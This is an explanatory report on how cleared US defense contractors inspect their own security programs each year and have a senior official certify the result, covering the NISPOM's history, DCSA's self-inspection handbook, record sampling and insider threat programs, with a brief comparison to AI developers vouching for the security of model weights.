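# Annual self-inspection and senior-official certification for cleared US defense contractors, and whether AI developers' security statements could follow the model

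## Who must inspect themselves, and under what rules

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the US government's program for protecting classified information held by private organizations. Its members range from one-person firms with a single classified contract to some of the largest companies in the country, and they include universities. Each must inspect its own security program at least once a year, in addition to receiving visits from government inspectors. Its senior management official, the person accountable for managing the facility, must then certify to the government in writing that the self-inspection took place and that the organization has acted on the results.

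Developers of advanced AI models are in a similar position with their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A developer that vouches for the security of its weights is reporting on itself, as a defense contractor does. But the contractor reports under a legal structure that took almost thirty years to build. Any case for copying the practice has to start with whom that structure binds and how they came to accept it.

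### How a company comes to hold a clearance

The program's rules are in its operating manual, the NISPOM, which has been a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, since 2021. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) defines a facility clearance as an administrative determination that an organization is eligible, from a security viewpoint, for access to classified information at a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and all lower ones. The clearance applies to the organization, and storing classified material on the premises requires separate approval.

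A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. A government contracting office, or a contractor that is already cleared, must sponsor it, and the request must rest on a legitimate government need for the company to see classified information. *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the Department of Defense notice that published the regulation, describes the usual process. An agency awards a contract that requires classified access, finds that the winner has no clearance, and sends a sponsorship letter to the responsible security agency. If bidders can prepare their offers without classified information, only the winner goes through the clearance process.

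The security agency then examines the company. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. Its senior management official and two other security officials must hold clearances of their own. It must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. A company under too much foreign ownership, control or influence stays ineligible until it adopts measures that satisfy the agency.

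Companies consent to these rules by contract. Most sign DD Form 441, the DoD Security Agreement, in which they agree to comply with the NISPOM and submit to inspections. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar form, while the Department of Energy has none and binds its contractors through the contract itself. Each classified contract also comes with a specification (DD Form 254 at the Department of Defense) that identifies which information needs protection.

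The security agency can invalidate a company's clearance, which shuts the company out of new classified contracts, or revoke it if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. Contractors must also take part in government security reviews to keep their clearance.

The government controls the classified information that contractors must protect. *Executive Order 12829* (1993, National Archives text) created the program to safeguard "Federal Government classified information" that agencies release to contractors. The regulation also covers classified information that contractors develop themselves, but only officials whom the government has designated in writing may make the original decision to classify information. Contractor employees who write new documents from classified sources carry over the existing classification, which is called derivative classification.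 According to *The NISPOM Rule*, a guidance page from DCSA, the main oversight agency, a contractor finishing a classified contract must return all information that the government provided or that the contract made deliverable. A company that loses its clearance must return all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

### The agencies and the people

Five federal bodies are cognizant security agencies (CSAs), each responsible for the compliance of the contractors under it: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. In 1995 there were four CSAs, and the Central Intelligence Agency had the role that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has now. Congress created the position of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, and the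 Department of Homeland Security became a CSA in 2015.

The Department of Defense has by far the widest reach. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), called the Defense Security Service (DSS) until 2019, oversees contractors for the whole department and for other agencies that have signed agreements with it. In 2020 there were 33 such agencies, and DCSA was responsible for about 12,500 cleared entities, counting headquarters, divisions, subsidiaries and branch offices separately. Above the CSAs, the National Security Council gives overall policy direction, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, implements and monitors the program. The National Archives' *Basic Laws and Authorities* reproduces these roles from the 1993 order. The Secretary of Defense issues the manual, as ISOO explains in its account of the program.

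Inside the company, four people carry the main duties:

- The senior management official (SMO) has ultimate authority over the facility's operations, appoints the facility security officer and the insider threat official, and signs the annual certification.
- The facility security officer (FSO) supervises the day-to-day measures that put the NISPOM into practice.
- The insider threat program senior official (ITPSO) sets up and runs the program for spotting employees who might misuse their access.
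- The information system security manager (ISSM) oversees the security of classified computer systems, and only a facility that processes classified information on its own systems needs one.

The company's list of key management personnel (KMP) always includes the SMO, FSO and ITPSO, and anyone else who can influence the company's management or its classified work. In a letter to industry on insider threat programs, DCSA (2026) reiterates that the ITPSO must be a US citizen and an employee, and that the annual self-inspection must cover the company's program.

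The SMO can delegate tasks to subordinates but remains accountable for the facility. In a small operation, the regulation lets one employee hold several of these positions. In a one-person company, the same individual runs the security program, inspects it and certifies the result. The rules therefore guarantee a senior signer, but not one who is independent of the work under inspection.

### Facilities that store classified material and facilities that do not

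A cleared company may keep classified material only if the CSA has also approved its safeguarding capability (its safes, vaults, alarms and procedures). Many kinds of work don't require this approval. For example, an engineering firm might send cleared staff to a shipyard or a military base and keep nothing classified in its own offices. In the program's terms, this firm is an "access elsewhere" or non-possessing facility, and a firm with storage approval is a possessing facility.

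Cleared contractors must inspect themselves whether they hold classified information at their own sites or their employees see it only elsewhere. The regulation places this duty on contractors in general, and it defines a contractor as any organization to which a cognizant security agency (CSA) has granted eligibility. It also gives the senior management official (SMO) authority over the protection of classified information when employees see it only at other contractors' sites or on government premises. On government premises, employees follow the host's security procedures, but their employer must still train them, keep their clearance records accurate and report what the government needs to know about them.

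The amount of inspection work varies widely between companies. The *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2013), an official guide for FSOs, divides the subject into 24 elements and treats five as common to every cleared company: the facility clearance itself, employees' access authorizations, security education, foreign ownership and classification. The other 19, among them storage, reproduction and classified computer systems, apply only to companies whose work involves them. The DSS Academy's 2006 edition had only three universal elements, and it warned companies to expand their checklists if they moved from non-possessing to possessing status. One company's certification may therefore rest on an inspection of a vault and a classified network, and another's mainly on a review of personnel files and training records.

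### How the duty became annual

Before the NISP, each agency set its own security requirements. The Department of Defense estimates that 21 agencies did so, and the type of safe a contractor needed for a given item could change from one contract to the next. President George H. W. Bush asked the National Security Council in April 1990 to explore a single program. On 6 January 1993 he signed Executive Order 12829, which called for a common manual. *Executive Order 12885* (Clinton, 1993) then gave the drafters more time, so that the manual could reflect decisions on a joint security commission's recommendations.

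The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (NISPOM), issued in January 1995, covered self-inspection in one sentence. It told contractors to review their security continually and to conduct a formal self-inspection at intervals consistent with risk management, but it required neither a report nor a signature. The loose interval was consistent with the manual's foreword, in which the Deputy Secretary of Defense presented the manual as the start of a process based on threat analysis and risk management. Under this approach, a company with little at stake could inspect itself less often than one with a great deal at stake.

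The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2006) replaced the 1995 edition but kept the sentence, and the 2006 and 2013 handbooks both quote it.

The first substantial tightening of the self-inspection rules was Change 2 to the 2006 manual, dated 18 May 2016. (Change 2 to the 1995 manual, from February 2001, did not touch self-inspection.) As amended, the Department of Defense's *DoD 5220.22-M* (2006) required contractors to prepare a formal report of each self-inspection, including its findings and how the company had resolved them, and to keep it through the next government inspection. It extended the inspection to samples of derivative classification and to the new insider threat program, which stemmed from a 2011 executive order. It also introduced an annual written certification by a senior management official that a self-inspection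 had taken place, that senior management had heard the results, that the company had taken appropriate corrective action, and that management fully supported the security program.

Change 2 required certification "on an annual basis", but the manual still called for a formal self-inspection "at intervals consistent with risk management principles". A separate chapter required contractors to test the security controls on their classified computer systems at least once a year, but that covered only one part of the program. Read literally, the 2016 text would have let an official base two successive certifications on a single inspection. The certification requirement probably led many companies to inspect every year anyway, since it is awkward to certify an old inspection as current.

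DSS's *ISL 2016-02* (2016), a letter to industry on the change, focused on the new paperwork. It told contractors to certify annually to DSS and to make their self-inspection reports available at its next assessment. DSS (2016) also revised the matrix it used to rate facilities. The matrix had listed giving DSS self-inspection results before its assessment as an example of what could earn a contractor extra credit. DSS removed that example because a formal report and a certification were now compulsory.

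The Department of Defense made the self-inspection annual in a regulation published on 21 December 2020. The regulation took effect on 24 February 2021 and gave contractors six months to comply. Section 117.7(h)(2) requires a formal self-inspection "at least annually and at intervals consistent with risk management principles," so a facility with higher risks may have to inspect itself more than once a year. The Code of Federal Regulations has no later amendment note for the section, so this wording dates from the original publication. DCSA's published list of key changes included the SMO's added responsibilities but not the new interval.

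Those responsibilities also changed the certification. In 2016 the signer was "a senior management official", which left a company some choice among its executives. Since 2021 it has been the SMO, a single official who has ultimate authority over the facility and must stay fully informed about its classified operations. The results must now be reported to the other KMP instead of "senior management". Because the regulation refers to the SMO "at the cleared facility", the duty to certify belongs to the individual facility, even when it is part of a large corporate group.

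### The yearly cycle

The certification largely determines the order of events, because the SMO certifies that certain things have already happened. The regulation does not set a calendar.

The FSO first works out which requirements apply to the facility and sets a date for the inspection. DCSA's current guide, the *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2021), advises meeting senior management beforehand to secure its support. The inspection covers records, equipment and working practices, and includes interviews with employees. The handbook arranges its checklists by section of the regulation, so each question corresponds to a rule.

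The contractor then writes its formal report and corrects the problems the inspection found. In practice these two steps overlap, because the report has to describe each issue and how the company resolved it. The contractor next briefs the other KMP, and the SMO then sends a written certification to the CSA, which is DCSA for most contractors. The company keeps the full report on file until the government completes its next security review, which the CSA schedules according to risk.

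## Planning and carrying out the self-inspection

The regulation specifies in three sentences what a self-inspection must contain and leaves most practical decisions to the contractor. DCSA has filled some of the gaps with a long handbook and guidance on timing. The facility security officer (FSO) must decide the rest, including who inspects and how many records to check.

### What the regulation requires

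The text in eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations) begins with five things to review. It does not define them, but in practice they divide roughly as follows:

- Classified activity is the work itself: who handles classified information, on which contracts and at which sites, including other organizations' sites.
- Classified information is the material, such as documents, drives and hardware, and how the company marks, stores and destroys it.
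- Classified information systems are the computers and networks that process it.
- The conditions of the overall security program include training, clearance records, visitor control and incident reporting.
- The insider threat program is a separate item, with checks of its own.

The inspection must also have "sufficient scope, depth, and frequency". Scope is the range of subjects covered, and depth is how closely the inspector examines each one. The regulation sets no numbers for any of the three, so contractors decide what is sufficient, and DCSA judges that decision at the next government security review.

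Management has to support both the inspection and the repairs that follow by giving the FSO enough time, letting inspectors interrupt project staff, and paying for new locks or training if the company needs them. The senior management official (SMO) will later certify that management fully supports the program, so an FSO who could not get an hour with a program manager has good reason to record that.

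Finally, the inspection must include samples of the contractor's derivative classification. The eCFR defines this as classifying a new document based on a properly marked source document or a classification guide from the contracting agency. Copying does not count. A company whose staff only read or photocopy classified reports therefore has nothing to sample, which is presumably why the rule applies only "as applicable".

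The samples have to represent the contractor's output, so ten documents by the FSO's nearest colleague would not be enough if fifteen other people also write classified reports. The parallel rule for federal agencies, also in the eCFR, requires a representative sample only from activities that generate significant amounts of classified information. The contractor rule has no such threshold, so even a company that produces five documents a year should review some of them.

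### When the inspection is due

DCSA reads "annually" as once per calendar year. A company that inspects itself on 1 January 2024 and again on 31 December 2025 has complied in both years, although the inspections are 730 days apart. A fault that appeared on 2 January 2024 could therefore last almost two years before the next self-inspection. A company could also inspect itself on 31 December and again on 1 January, and meet the requirement for both years.

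The Department of Commerce has a tighter rule for reviews of its own bureaus' classified holdings. Each review must take place between 180 and 365 days after the previous one, which prevents both the two-year gap and reviews bunched close together.

Facilities with higher risks may have to inspect themselves more often, so DCSA could presumably object to a 730-day gap between inspections at one with a lot of classified hardware. Contractors with classified information systems must also inspect those systems' components every 12 months, regardless of the calendar year. If they want to inspect everything in one visit, they have to do the full self-inspection every 12 months too.

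A newly cleared company has 12 months to complete its first inspection, so a company cleared in October 2026 could finish 2026 without one and still be on time.

The regulation requires contractors to review their programs "on a continuing basis" in addition to conducting the formal inspection. An FSO who checks a safe log, for example, is doing part of this continuing review, but the check does not replace the formal inspection.

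### DCSA's handbook

DCSA published its *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* in June 2021. It reissued the file that October as version 4 to fix technical problems that users had reported, as it told FSOs in its monthly newsletter, *Voice of Industry* (2021). No later edition seems to have appeared.

Contractors do not have to use the handbook, which carries a notice that it lacks the force of law. In DCSA's *NAESOC Resources*, the office that oversees many companies without classified storage recommends it only as a "Best Practice". Some of the handbook's questions on classified systems refer to DCSA's old process manual, but contractors now follow the DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* page. An FSO who works only from the checklists could therefore test a system against outdated guidance.

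Before the inspection begins, DCSA suggests that the FSO gather the results of the last government review, the specifications for each classified contract, and the personnel records, and read the company's website and press releases. The website and press releases are probably included partly because companies may not use their clearance in advertising, and the handbook includes a question about this. The FSO can also ask the local DCSA counterintelligence agent about current threats to the company's technology.

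The FSO then works through the handbook, a fillable file whose later sections depend on the earlier ones. The section on risk exposure has 18 statements to tick if they apply. Six of them, such as "My facility has Classified Information Systems", open additional checklists. Most of the others describe business practices, such as overseas travel, reliance on outside suppliers, or employing non-US citizens where government work takes place. Those add no checklist, but they help the inspector decide where to look harder.

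The checklists in the June 2021 version contain 234 questions:

| Group of checklists | Questions | Who completes them |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 88 | Every cleared company |
| Safeguarding | 74 | Companies that store classified material |
| Information systems | 20 | Companies with classified systems |
| Other special subjects | 52 | Companies with classified subcontracts, international work, nuclear weapon design information or secure communications equipment |

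Each question is accompanied by the paragraph of the regulation behind it, a choice of yes, no or not applicable, and a space headed "How Implemented/Notes". At the end of each checklist, the FSO summarizes past findings and improvements and rates the program's design and results on separate five-point scales. The top grade on each scale is "Superb benchmark program". DCSA gives no criteria for awarding it, so the ratings are probably more useful for comparing one year with the next at the same facility than for comparing facilities.

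The last main section is a log of findings. The file can create an entry for every "no" answer, with fields for the type of problem, its status and its resolution. The FSO can add other observations by hand.

An appendix suggests interview questions for employees, including those without clearances. An interviewer might ask an uncleared receptionist what to do with an unprotected classified document, or a cleared engineer who else can open a particular safe. DCSA recommends talking to people in sales, contracts, human resources and the mail room as well as those on classified projects, and asking open rather than leading questions. The contractor rule does not mention interviews.

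### What counts as evidence

A completed checklist can be accurate and still prove very little. One safeguarding question is whether the company has a system of security checks at the end of each working day, and whether employees carry them out as the procedures require. Both parts share one box, so an FSO who knows that a written procedure exists could tick "yes" without checking whether employees follow it.

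The procedure shows what employees should do. Signed check sheets are better evidence of what they do, though they show only that somebody signed. An alarm system's log is better still, because the system automatically records when the last person left the room. If the sheets and the log disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The inspector can also stand in the room at closing time and see whether the employee checks that each safe is locked.

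Comparing two records that different people or machines produced is often the easiest good test. Another question in the *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* is whether employees receive training before the company authorizes them to classify documents derivatively. The inspector has to compare the date on each employee's training certificate with the date of that employee's first derivatively classified document, because an engineer who wrote a classified report in March and took the course in May also has a valid certificate.

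The wording of a question also affects what the FSO learns. In the handbook, DCSA asks whether the company has reviewed and submitted all its adverse information reports, which flag that a cleared employee may have become a security concern. The natural answer is yes. On an older government training checklist, *Self Inspection Check List*, the FSO has to state which reports the company has submitted since the last inspection and describe the criteria for submitting one. An FSO who has no criteria will notice this when trying to answer. An FSO can give the same kind of answer in the handbook's "How Implemented/Notes" space, but can also leave it blank.

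DCSA advises asking employees in interviews to demonstrate their tasks as well as describe them, for example by preparing a classified package for shipment. A description alone can mislead the inspector, because an employee may know the rule but skip a step out of habit, or may do the job correctly by copying a colleague without ever having learned the rule. But people are more careful when watched, so a good demonstration shows that an employee can follow the procedure, but not whether they usually do.

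The *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* of 2013 already warned FSOs against using it only as a checklist.

### Who inspects, how often and with how much warning

DCSA assumes in its handbook that the FSO will do the inspecting. This makes sense because the FSO knows the program, has the right clearance, and costs nothing extra. But the FSO also runs most of what needs inspecting and is unlikely to notice their own misunderstandings of the rules.

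Another problem is that the FSO has to assess a superior, the SMO, who appoints the FSO and then certifies the inspection. The first checklist in the handbook begins with five questions about the SMO, including whether the SMO is fully informed about the facility's classified operations.

A company can instead bring in a consultant, an internal auditor or an FSO from another site, though the regulation does not require it. An outsider is more likely to question local habits, but must hold a clearance, have a legitimate need to see the material, and learn how the facility works. Borrowing an FSO from a subsidiary also takes care, because a parent company and its subsidiary must treat each other like a prime contractor and its subcontractor when they share classified information. It probably makes sense for most companies to have the FSO do most of the inspection and someone else check the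 areas the FSO runs personally and the questions about the SMO.

A company can do the inspection all at once or in stages over the year. A single inspection gives management a picture of the whole program at one time and makes it easy to show that a formal inspection took place. Staged reviews are easier to fit around other duties, but they find faults sooner only if the FSO checks the same subject more than once a year. A fault that begins at a random time goes undetected, on average, for half the interval between checks, which is six months with annual checks and six weeks with quarterly ones. A company that inspects its safes every spring and its training records every autumn spreads out the work but still takes six months on average to find a fault. It makes sense to reserve quarterly checks for things that change often, such as access lists, and to finish the year with a formal inspection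 that has a date and a report.

DCSA suggests scheduling meetings in advance and announcing the inspection to all employees. People can then have their records ready, and they are less likely to treat an interview as an accusation. But they can also tidy up beforehand, so an announced inspection mostly shows how the facility looks at the time of the inspection rather than during the rest of the year.

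The government generally gives notice of its own reviews, but it may arrive unannounced. A contractor can also use both approaches in its self-inspection. Interviews and document reviews need appointments. Checks of everyday habits, such as locking safes, escorting visitors and leaving phones outside, reveal more when nobody expects them. These unannounced checks still need a little planning, because an unexpected alarm test may bring out a real response team.

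### How many records to check

Inspectors rarely have time to read every record. If a fraction *p* of a large set of records is faulty and an inspector draws *n* records from the set at random, the chance of finding no faulty records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An inspector who draws 20 records will therefore find no faulty ones about 12% of the time if 10% of the set is faulty (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and about 67% of the time if 2% is faulty.

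| Share of records that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 20 misses every fault | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty records are thus usually enough to reveal a widespread bad habit, but too few to reliably reveal an occasional lapse. If 14% of the records were faulty, an inspector would still draw 20 sound ones about one time in twenty. An FSO who finds nothing wrong in 20 records can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 14%, but not that it is close to zero.

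The formula assumes a random draw, so the percentages do not apply if the FSO takes the top 20 files in the drawer or lets each department choose which files to hand over. For small sets, the formula slightly overstates the chance of missing every faulty record, because each sound record the inspector draws leaves a higher share of faulty ones behind. With 12 faulty records among 120, a sample of 20 misses them all about 10% of the time, rather than the 12% the formula gives.

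Whether to sample also depends on how much harm one fault could do. One missing Top Secret document may be a serious loss, unlike a missing signature on a training form. The handbook therefore includes a question about a complete annual inventory of Top Secret material, and a sample would not satisfy it. Sampling also often makes little sense for electronic records, because software can compare all of them in a few minutes. It is most useful where a person has to read and judge each item, as with derivative classification.

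### An example facility

A hypothetical engineering company has 120 cleared employees at one site. It keeps Secret documents in six safes in an alarmed room. The same room houses its one classified system, which has ten workstations and a printer. Over the past year, 16 engineers have each written 25 classified documents, 400 in all. The company has no classified subcontracts and no foreign work.

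The company last inspected itself, including the system, in the first week of March 2026. Under DCSA's calendar-year reading, most of the next inspection could wait until 31 December 2027, but the system components are due again by early March 2027. The FSO schedules everything for the last two weeks of February 2027. An FSO from another of the company's sites comes for three days to check the training and clearance records, which the local FSO maintains, and to answer the questions about the SMO.

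In the section on risk exposure, the FSO ticks the statements on safeguarding, classified systems, overseas travel and trade shows. The facility therefore has to answer 182 of the 234 questions: 88 common questions, 74 on safeguarding and 20 on information systems. The statements on travel and trade shows add no questions, but they prompt the FSO to interview two engineers who have just returned from a conference abroad.

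The plan for the main checks, apart from those on insider threats, looks like this:

| Subject | Total | Checked | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance records | 120 | 120 | Compare the government's personnel system with the staff list for each contract |
| Yearly security training | 120 | 120 | Look for gaps of more than 12 months |
| Training of derivative classifiers | 16 | 16 | Compare training dates with document dates |
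| New classified documents | 400 | 48 | Read three by each engineer against the source or guide |
| End-of-day check sheets | 250 | 30 | Compare random days with the alarm log |
| Safes | 6 | 6 | Review combination records, and visit unannounced at closing time |
| System components | 11 | 11 | Compare the equipment in the room with the approved list |
| Employee interviews | 120 | 24 | Choose people from every department, and ask some for demonstrations |

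The training records show that yearly training is up to date and that all 16 engineers have retrained within the past two years, the maximum interval for derivative classifiers according to Jones, in *NISPOM in 2026*. The comparison of clearance records, however, shows that three employees still have access to Secret information for a contract that ended in the autumn, and none of them has other classified work. The full comparison took an hour, and a sample of 20 would have missed all three about 58% of the time.

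Three of the 48 documents are by the same engineer, and all three cite a classification guide that the customer has replaced. The FSO pulls that engineer's other 22 documents and finds the same mistake in each. The way the FSO chose the sample mattered more than its size. Twenty documents drawn at random from the 400 would have missed this engineer's work about 27% of the time, while a sample of just one document from each of the 16 engineers would always have included it.

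Scattered mistakes are harder to catch. If eight of the 400 documents had unrelated marking errors, a sample of 48 would miss all eight about 36% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the FSO would have to read 124 documents. At ten minutes each, that would take about 21 hours instead of eight. The FSO decides that the larger sample is not worth the time this year and records the reason in the file so that a DCSA reviewer can see that the smaller sample was deliberate.

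The end-of-day sheets are initialed for all 30 days. But on two of those days, an employee recorded checking the safes at 17:30, when the alarm log shows that the room had been empty and the alarm on since 16:50. In an interview, the employee explains that he fills in the sheet at his desk before going home and usually remembers to look at the safes first. On the unannounced visit, all six safes are locked. The FSO still changes the answer to that question from "yes" to "no", because the sheets don't prove that the checks take place.

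The walk around the system takes twenty minutes and reveals a second printer that someone connected in November and nobody added to the approved list.

The facility now has four "no" answers, and the handbook file turns each into an entry in the findings log. The FSO fixes the access records the same afternoon, but needs to set that entry's status to "Closed" before changing the answer to "yes". Otherwise, the entry will be lost when the FSO next refreshes the log, because the file deletes any open finding whose answer is no longer "no", along with the FSO's account of what was wrong and how the company fixed it.

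## Running the insider threat program and testing it

The insider threat program is the newest thing a contractor has to inspect, and probably the hardest to inspect. An inspector can check that a safe is locked by pulling on its handle. But most facilities probably have no malicious insider at any given time, so an inspector has to judge the program largely by how it would cope with one.

### From WikiLeaks to the contractor rule

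In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from government networks and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. The government set up a committee in response. According to the White House, the committee's proposals led to Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed on 7 October 2011.

*Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) requires agencies that operate or use classified networks to run an insider threat program, assess their own compliance and report the results every year to a committee of senior officials. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write standards and carry out independent assessments. Self-assessment therefore came with an outside check from the start. That check is less strict than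 the one contractors face, because the task force must consult an agency's head before examining its facilities, while DCSA can visit a contractor unannounced.

A national policy and a set of minimum standards followed on 21 November 2012, and both appear in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). They define an insider threat as the threat that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security, which covers careless employees as well as spies. Agencies must monitor user activity on all their classified networks and combine records from across the organization, including payroll files, print logs and polygraph reports.

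The standards bind only the executive branch. The Department of Defense extended the requirement to contractors in May 2016, through Change 2 to the NISPOM. DSS gave them until 30 November to have a written plan and told them to self-certify that it was in place and current. Reviewers began checking in December.

Two events had made the matter more urgent by then. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a large collection of secret National Security Agency documents. That September Aaron Alexis, a cleared employee of a Navy subcontractor, shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. A law firm's article on JD Supra, *Insider Threat Programs*, says Snowden's leak apparently helped prompt the contractor rule, while DCSA's *Insider Threat* page presents the rule as a response to the shooting. The government had already ordered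 agencies to set up programs in 2011, and an earlier notice to contractors, *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, traces the contractors' requirements to that order.

### The current minimum

DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter 2026-01* (2026), dated 20 May, brings the requirements together:

- The contractor keeps written procedures for the program. DCSA offers a sample plan.
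- The insider threat program senior official (ITPSO) holds a clearance at the facility's level and has the authority to manage the program. If someone else is the facility security officer (FSO), the FSO must be an integral part of the team.
- The program gathers, integrates and reports information that may indicate an insider threat.
- Program staff complete specialized training once. It covers counterintelligence, how to respond to a suspected threat, the laws on handling records, and privacy and civil liberties.
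- All cleared employees take awareness training before they first see classified information and every year afterwards. They learn how adversaries recruit insiders, which behavior to look out for and how to report it.

DCSA cites section 117.7(b)(4) of the regulation as the basis for requiring written procedures, but that paragraph does not mention any. Paragraph 117.7(e) is probably a firmer basis, since it lets the agency require written procedures where it finds them necessary to protect classified information. The letter lacks the force of law, but a contractor would still be unwise to go without written procedures, because DCSA assesses the program and expects to see a plan.

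Companies with classified computer systems must also monitor what users do on them. Section 117.18 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows automated or manual monitoring, so a small company may have someone read the logs. Banners and user agreements must tell users about their rights and responsibilities, and the monitoring results can be used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.

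A company without classified systems has nothing to monitor under this section. If its staff work on a customer's network, the customer sees what they do there and the employer knows about their debts and disciplinary record, but neither has both kinds of information unless they share it. At a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, an industry member was still asking for the status of a government policy on sharing insider threat information (NISPPAC, 2026).

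### From scattered signals to a report

Consider a hypothetical contractor with 300 cleared employees and a classified network. Over seven months, five people each notice something about the same engineer.

| Month | Signal | Who notices | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | He sends an angry email after missing a promotion | Human resources | Disappointment |
| June | A court orders the company to deduct a debt from his wages | Payroll | An expensive divorce |
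| July | He mentions a trip abroad that he has not reported | A colleague | He forgot |
| August | He enters the classified area on nine evenings | FSO | A deadline |
| September | He prints 340 pages from a project he does not work on | Information system security manager (ISSM) | He is helping a friend |

If the program exists only on paper, all five accept the innocent explanation and don't share what they know. In a program that works, the plan requires payroll to send every such court order to the ITPSO. Financial trouble is one of the 13 adjudicative guidelines, the subjects the government considers when deciding who may hold a clearance. The ITPSO therefore opens a file in June, and the company sends DCSA an adverse information report without waiting for anything else to happen.

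The colleague remembers the awareness training and tells the FSO about the trip in July. In September the ISSM finds the print job during a weekly log review and asks the ITPSO whether the engineer belongs to that project. He does not, and the project's manager has not asked him for help. The ITPSO calls in human resources, the FSO, the ISSM and a lawyer the same day. The evening visits look odd only once the team puts the records in date order. The lawyer tells the team to use only records the company already holds and to stay out of the engineer's personal accounts.

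The company does not have to establish what the engineer did with the pages, because contractors must promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of any "actual, probable, or possible espionage". The FSO phones the field office that afternoon, follows up in writing and sends DCSA a copy. The report gives dates, page counts and the source of each record. It leaves out a rumor about the engineer's politics, because the regulation bars adverse information reports based on "rumor or innuendo".

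The team asks the FBI for advice before confronting the engineer or cutting off his access. Locking him out would warn him, but the company might lose another 340 pages if he keeps his access. Letting him resign wouldn't settle the matter, because the company's duty to report adverse information continues after an employee leaves.

He may still be innocent. Perhaps a former colleague asked him to check some calculations and never told the manager.

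### Who sits on the team, and what they may look at

The regulation requires only the ITPSO and the FSO, who can be the same person. *Insider Threat Programs for the Critical Manufacturing Sector*, a 2019 guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends a team from security, human resources, information technology and legal. In the invented case, a team without human resources would have missed the first signal, and a team without the ISSM would have missed the most important signal. But each extra member also learns about a colleague's debts. A sensible compromise is a core of two or three people who see every case and call in others as needed.

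The team also needs a rule for cases involving its own members. An employee who suspects the ITPSO should be able to report to the senior management official (SMO) or a government hotline. In a one-person company, the ITPSO is the only person the program covers.

Companies also have to decide what information counts as a sign of insider risk. *Insider Risk Policy* (2026), from the software company Trellix, sorts its indicators into seven groups: career and performance, security compliance, technical activity, finances, alcohol and drugs, personal conduct, and criminal conduct. Only technical activity and security compliance mainly concern work with protected information. Most of the others concern an employee's private life, and they are the main reason people object to these programs.

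Federal agencies have to meet more detailed privacy rules than contractors. Under the 2012 standards, an agency must consult its lawyers and its civil liberties and privacy officials when developing its program, restrict access to the records, and arrange oversight reviews. The contractor regulation calls for programs "consistent with" those standards, but it specifies only training in privacy law for program staff and limits on who can use the monitoring logs. Contractors could adopt the agencies' safeguards at little cost, for example by having a lawyer approve each new source of data and setting a date for deleting the files of people the team has cleared of suspicion.

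The 2011 order forbids using the activities it directs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But a log reviewer might easily flag an employee who gathers documents before making a lawful complaint to an inspector general, because in the logs this looks much like preparing a leak. The plan should therefore require the team to get legal advice before it looks into contacts with inspectors general, Congress or hotlines.

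### False alarms

Malicious insiders are rare, so even an accurate warning system mostly flags innocent people. If a fraction *r* of employees are malicious insiders, and the system flags a fraction *s* of them and a fraction *f* of everyone else, the share of flagged employees who are malicious insiders is *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose that one cleared employee in 10,000 is a malicious insider, and that a signal flags 90% of insiders and 1% of other people. Among 100,000 cleared employees, it would flag 9 of the 10 insiders and about 1,000 others. These rates are invented, but the table shows how much the result depends on the rule for opening a case.

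| Rule for opening a case | Insiders flagged | Others flagged | Share who are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One signal with a stricter threshold (catches 50% of insiders, 0.1% of others) | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Two unrelated signals | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Two signals that often share an innocent cause | 8.1 | 200 | 3.9% |

The third row gives the best reason to combine records from different departments, because requiring two signals removes 99% of the false alarms and loses only one insider in ten. But it removes that many false alarms only if the signals are unrelated among innocent people. The fourth row assumes that one in five innocent people with the first signal also has the second. A divorce can cause debts, bad moods and late evenings at the office, so after one of these signs, a second one adds little evidence. A divorce doesn't explain printing 340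 pages from someone else's project, so that signal should count for much more than another sign of personal trouble.

Awareness training can encourage the opposite mistake. *Insider Threat Awareness*, from the government's Center for Development of Security Excellence, teaches that malicious acts are seldom impulsive and usually follow a perceived life crisis. This may well be true, but nearly everyone has a crisis at some point, and very few people become spies. The finding is a better reason to offer help early, such as a debt adviser or time off, than to open an investigation, and help does little damage if the employee is innocent.

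An unfounded report can lead the government to suspend an employee's clearance, and the employee may then lose the job that depends on it. The law can also let the government withhold the name of a person who gave information in confidence, which makes the report harder to rebut. The company has more protection, because the regulation cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 appeals court decision, for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports that the rules require.

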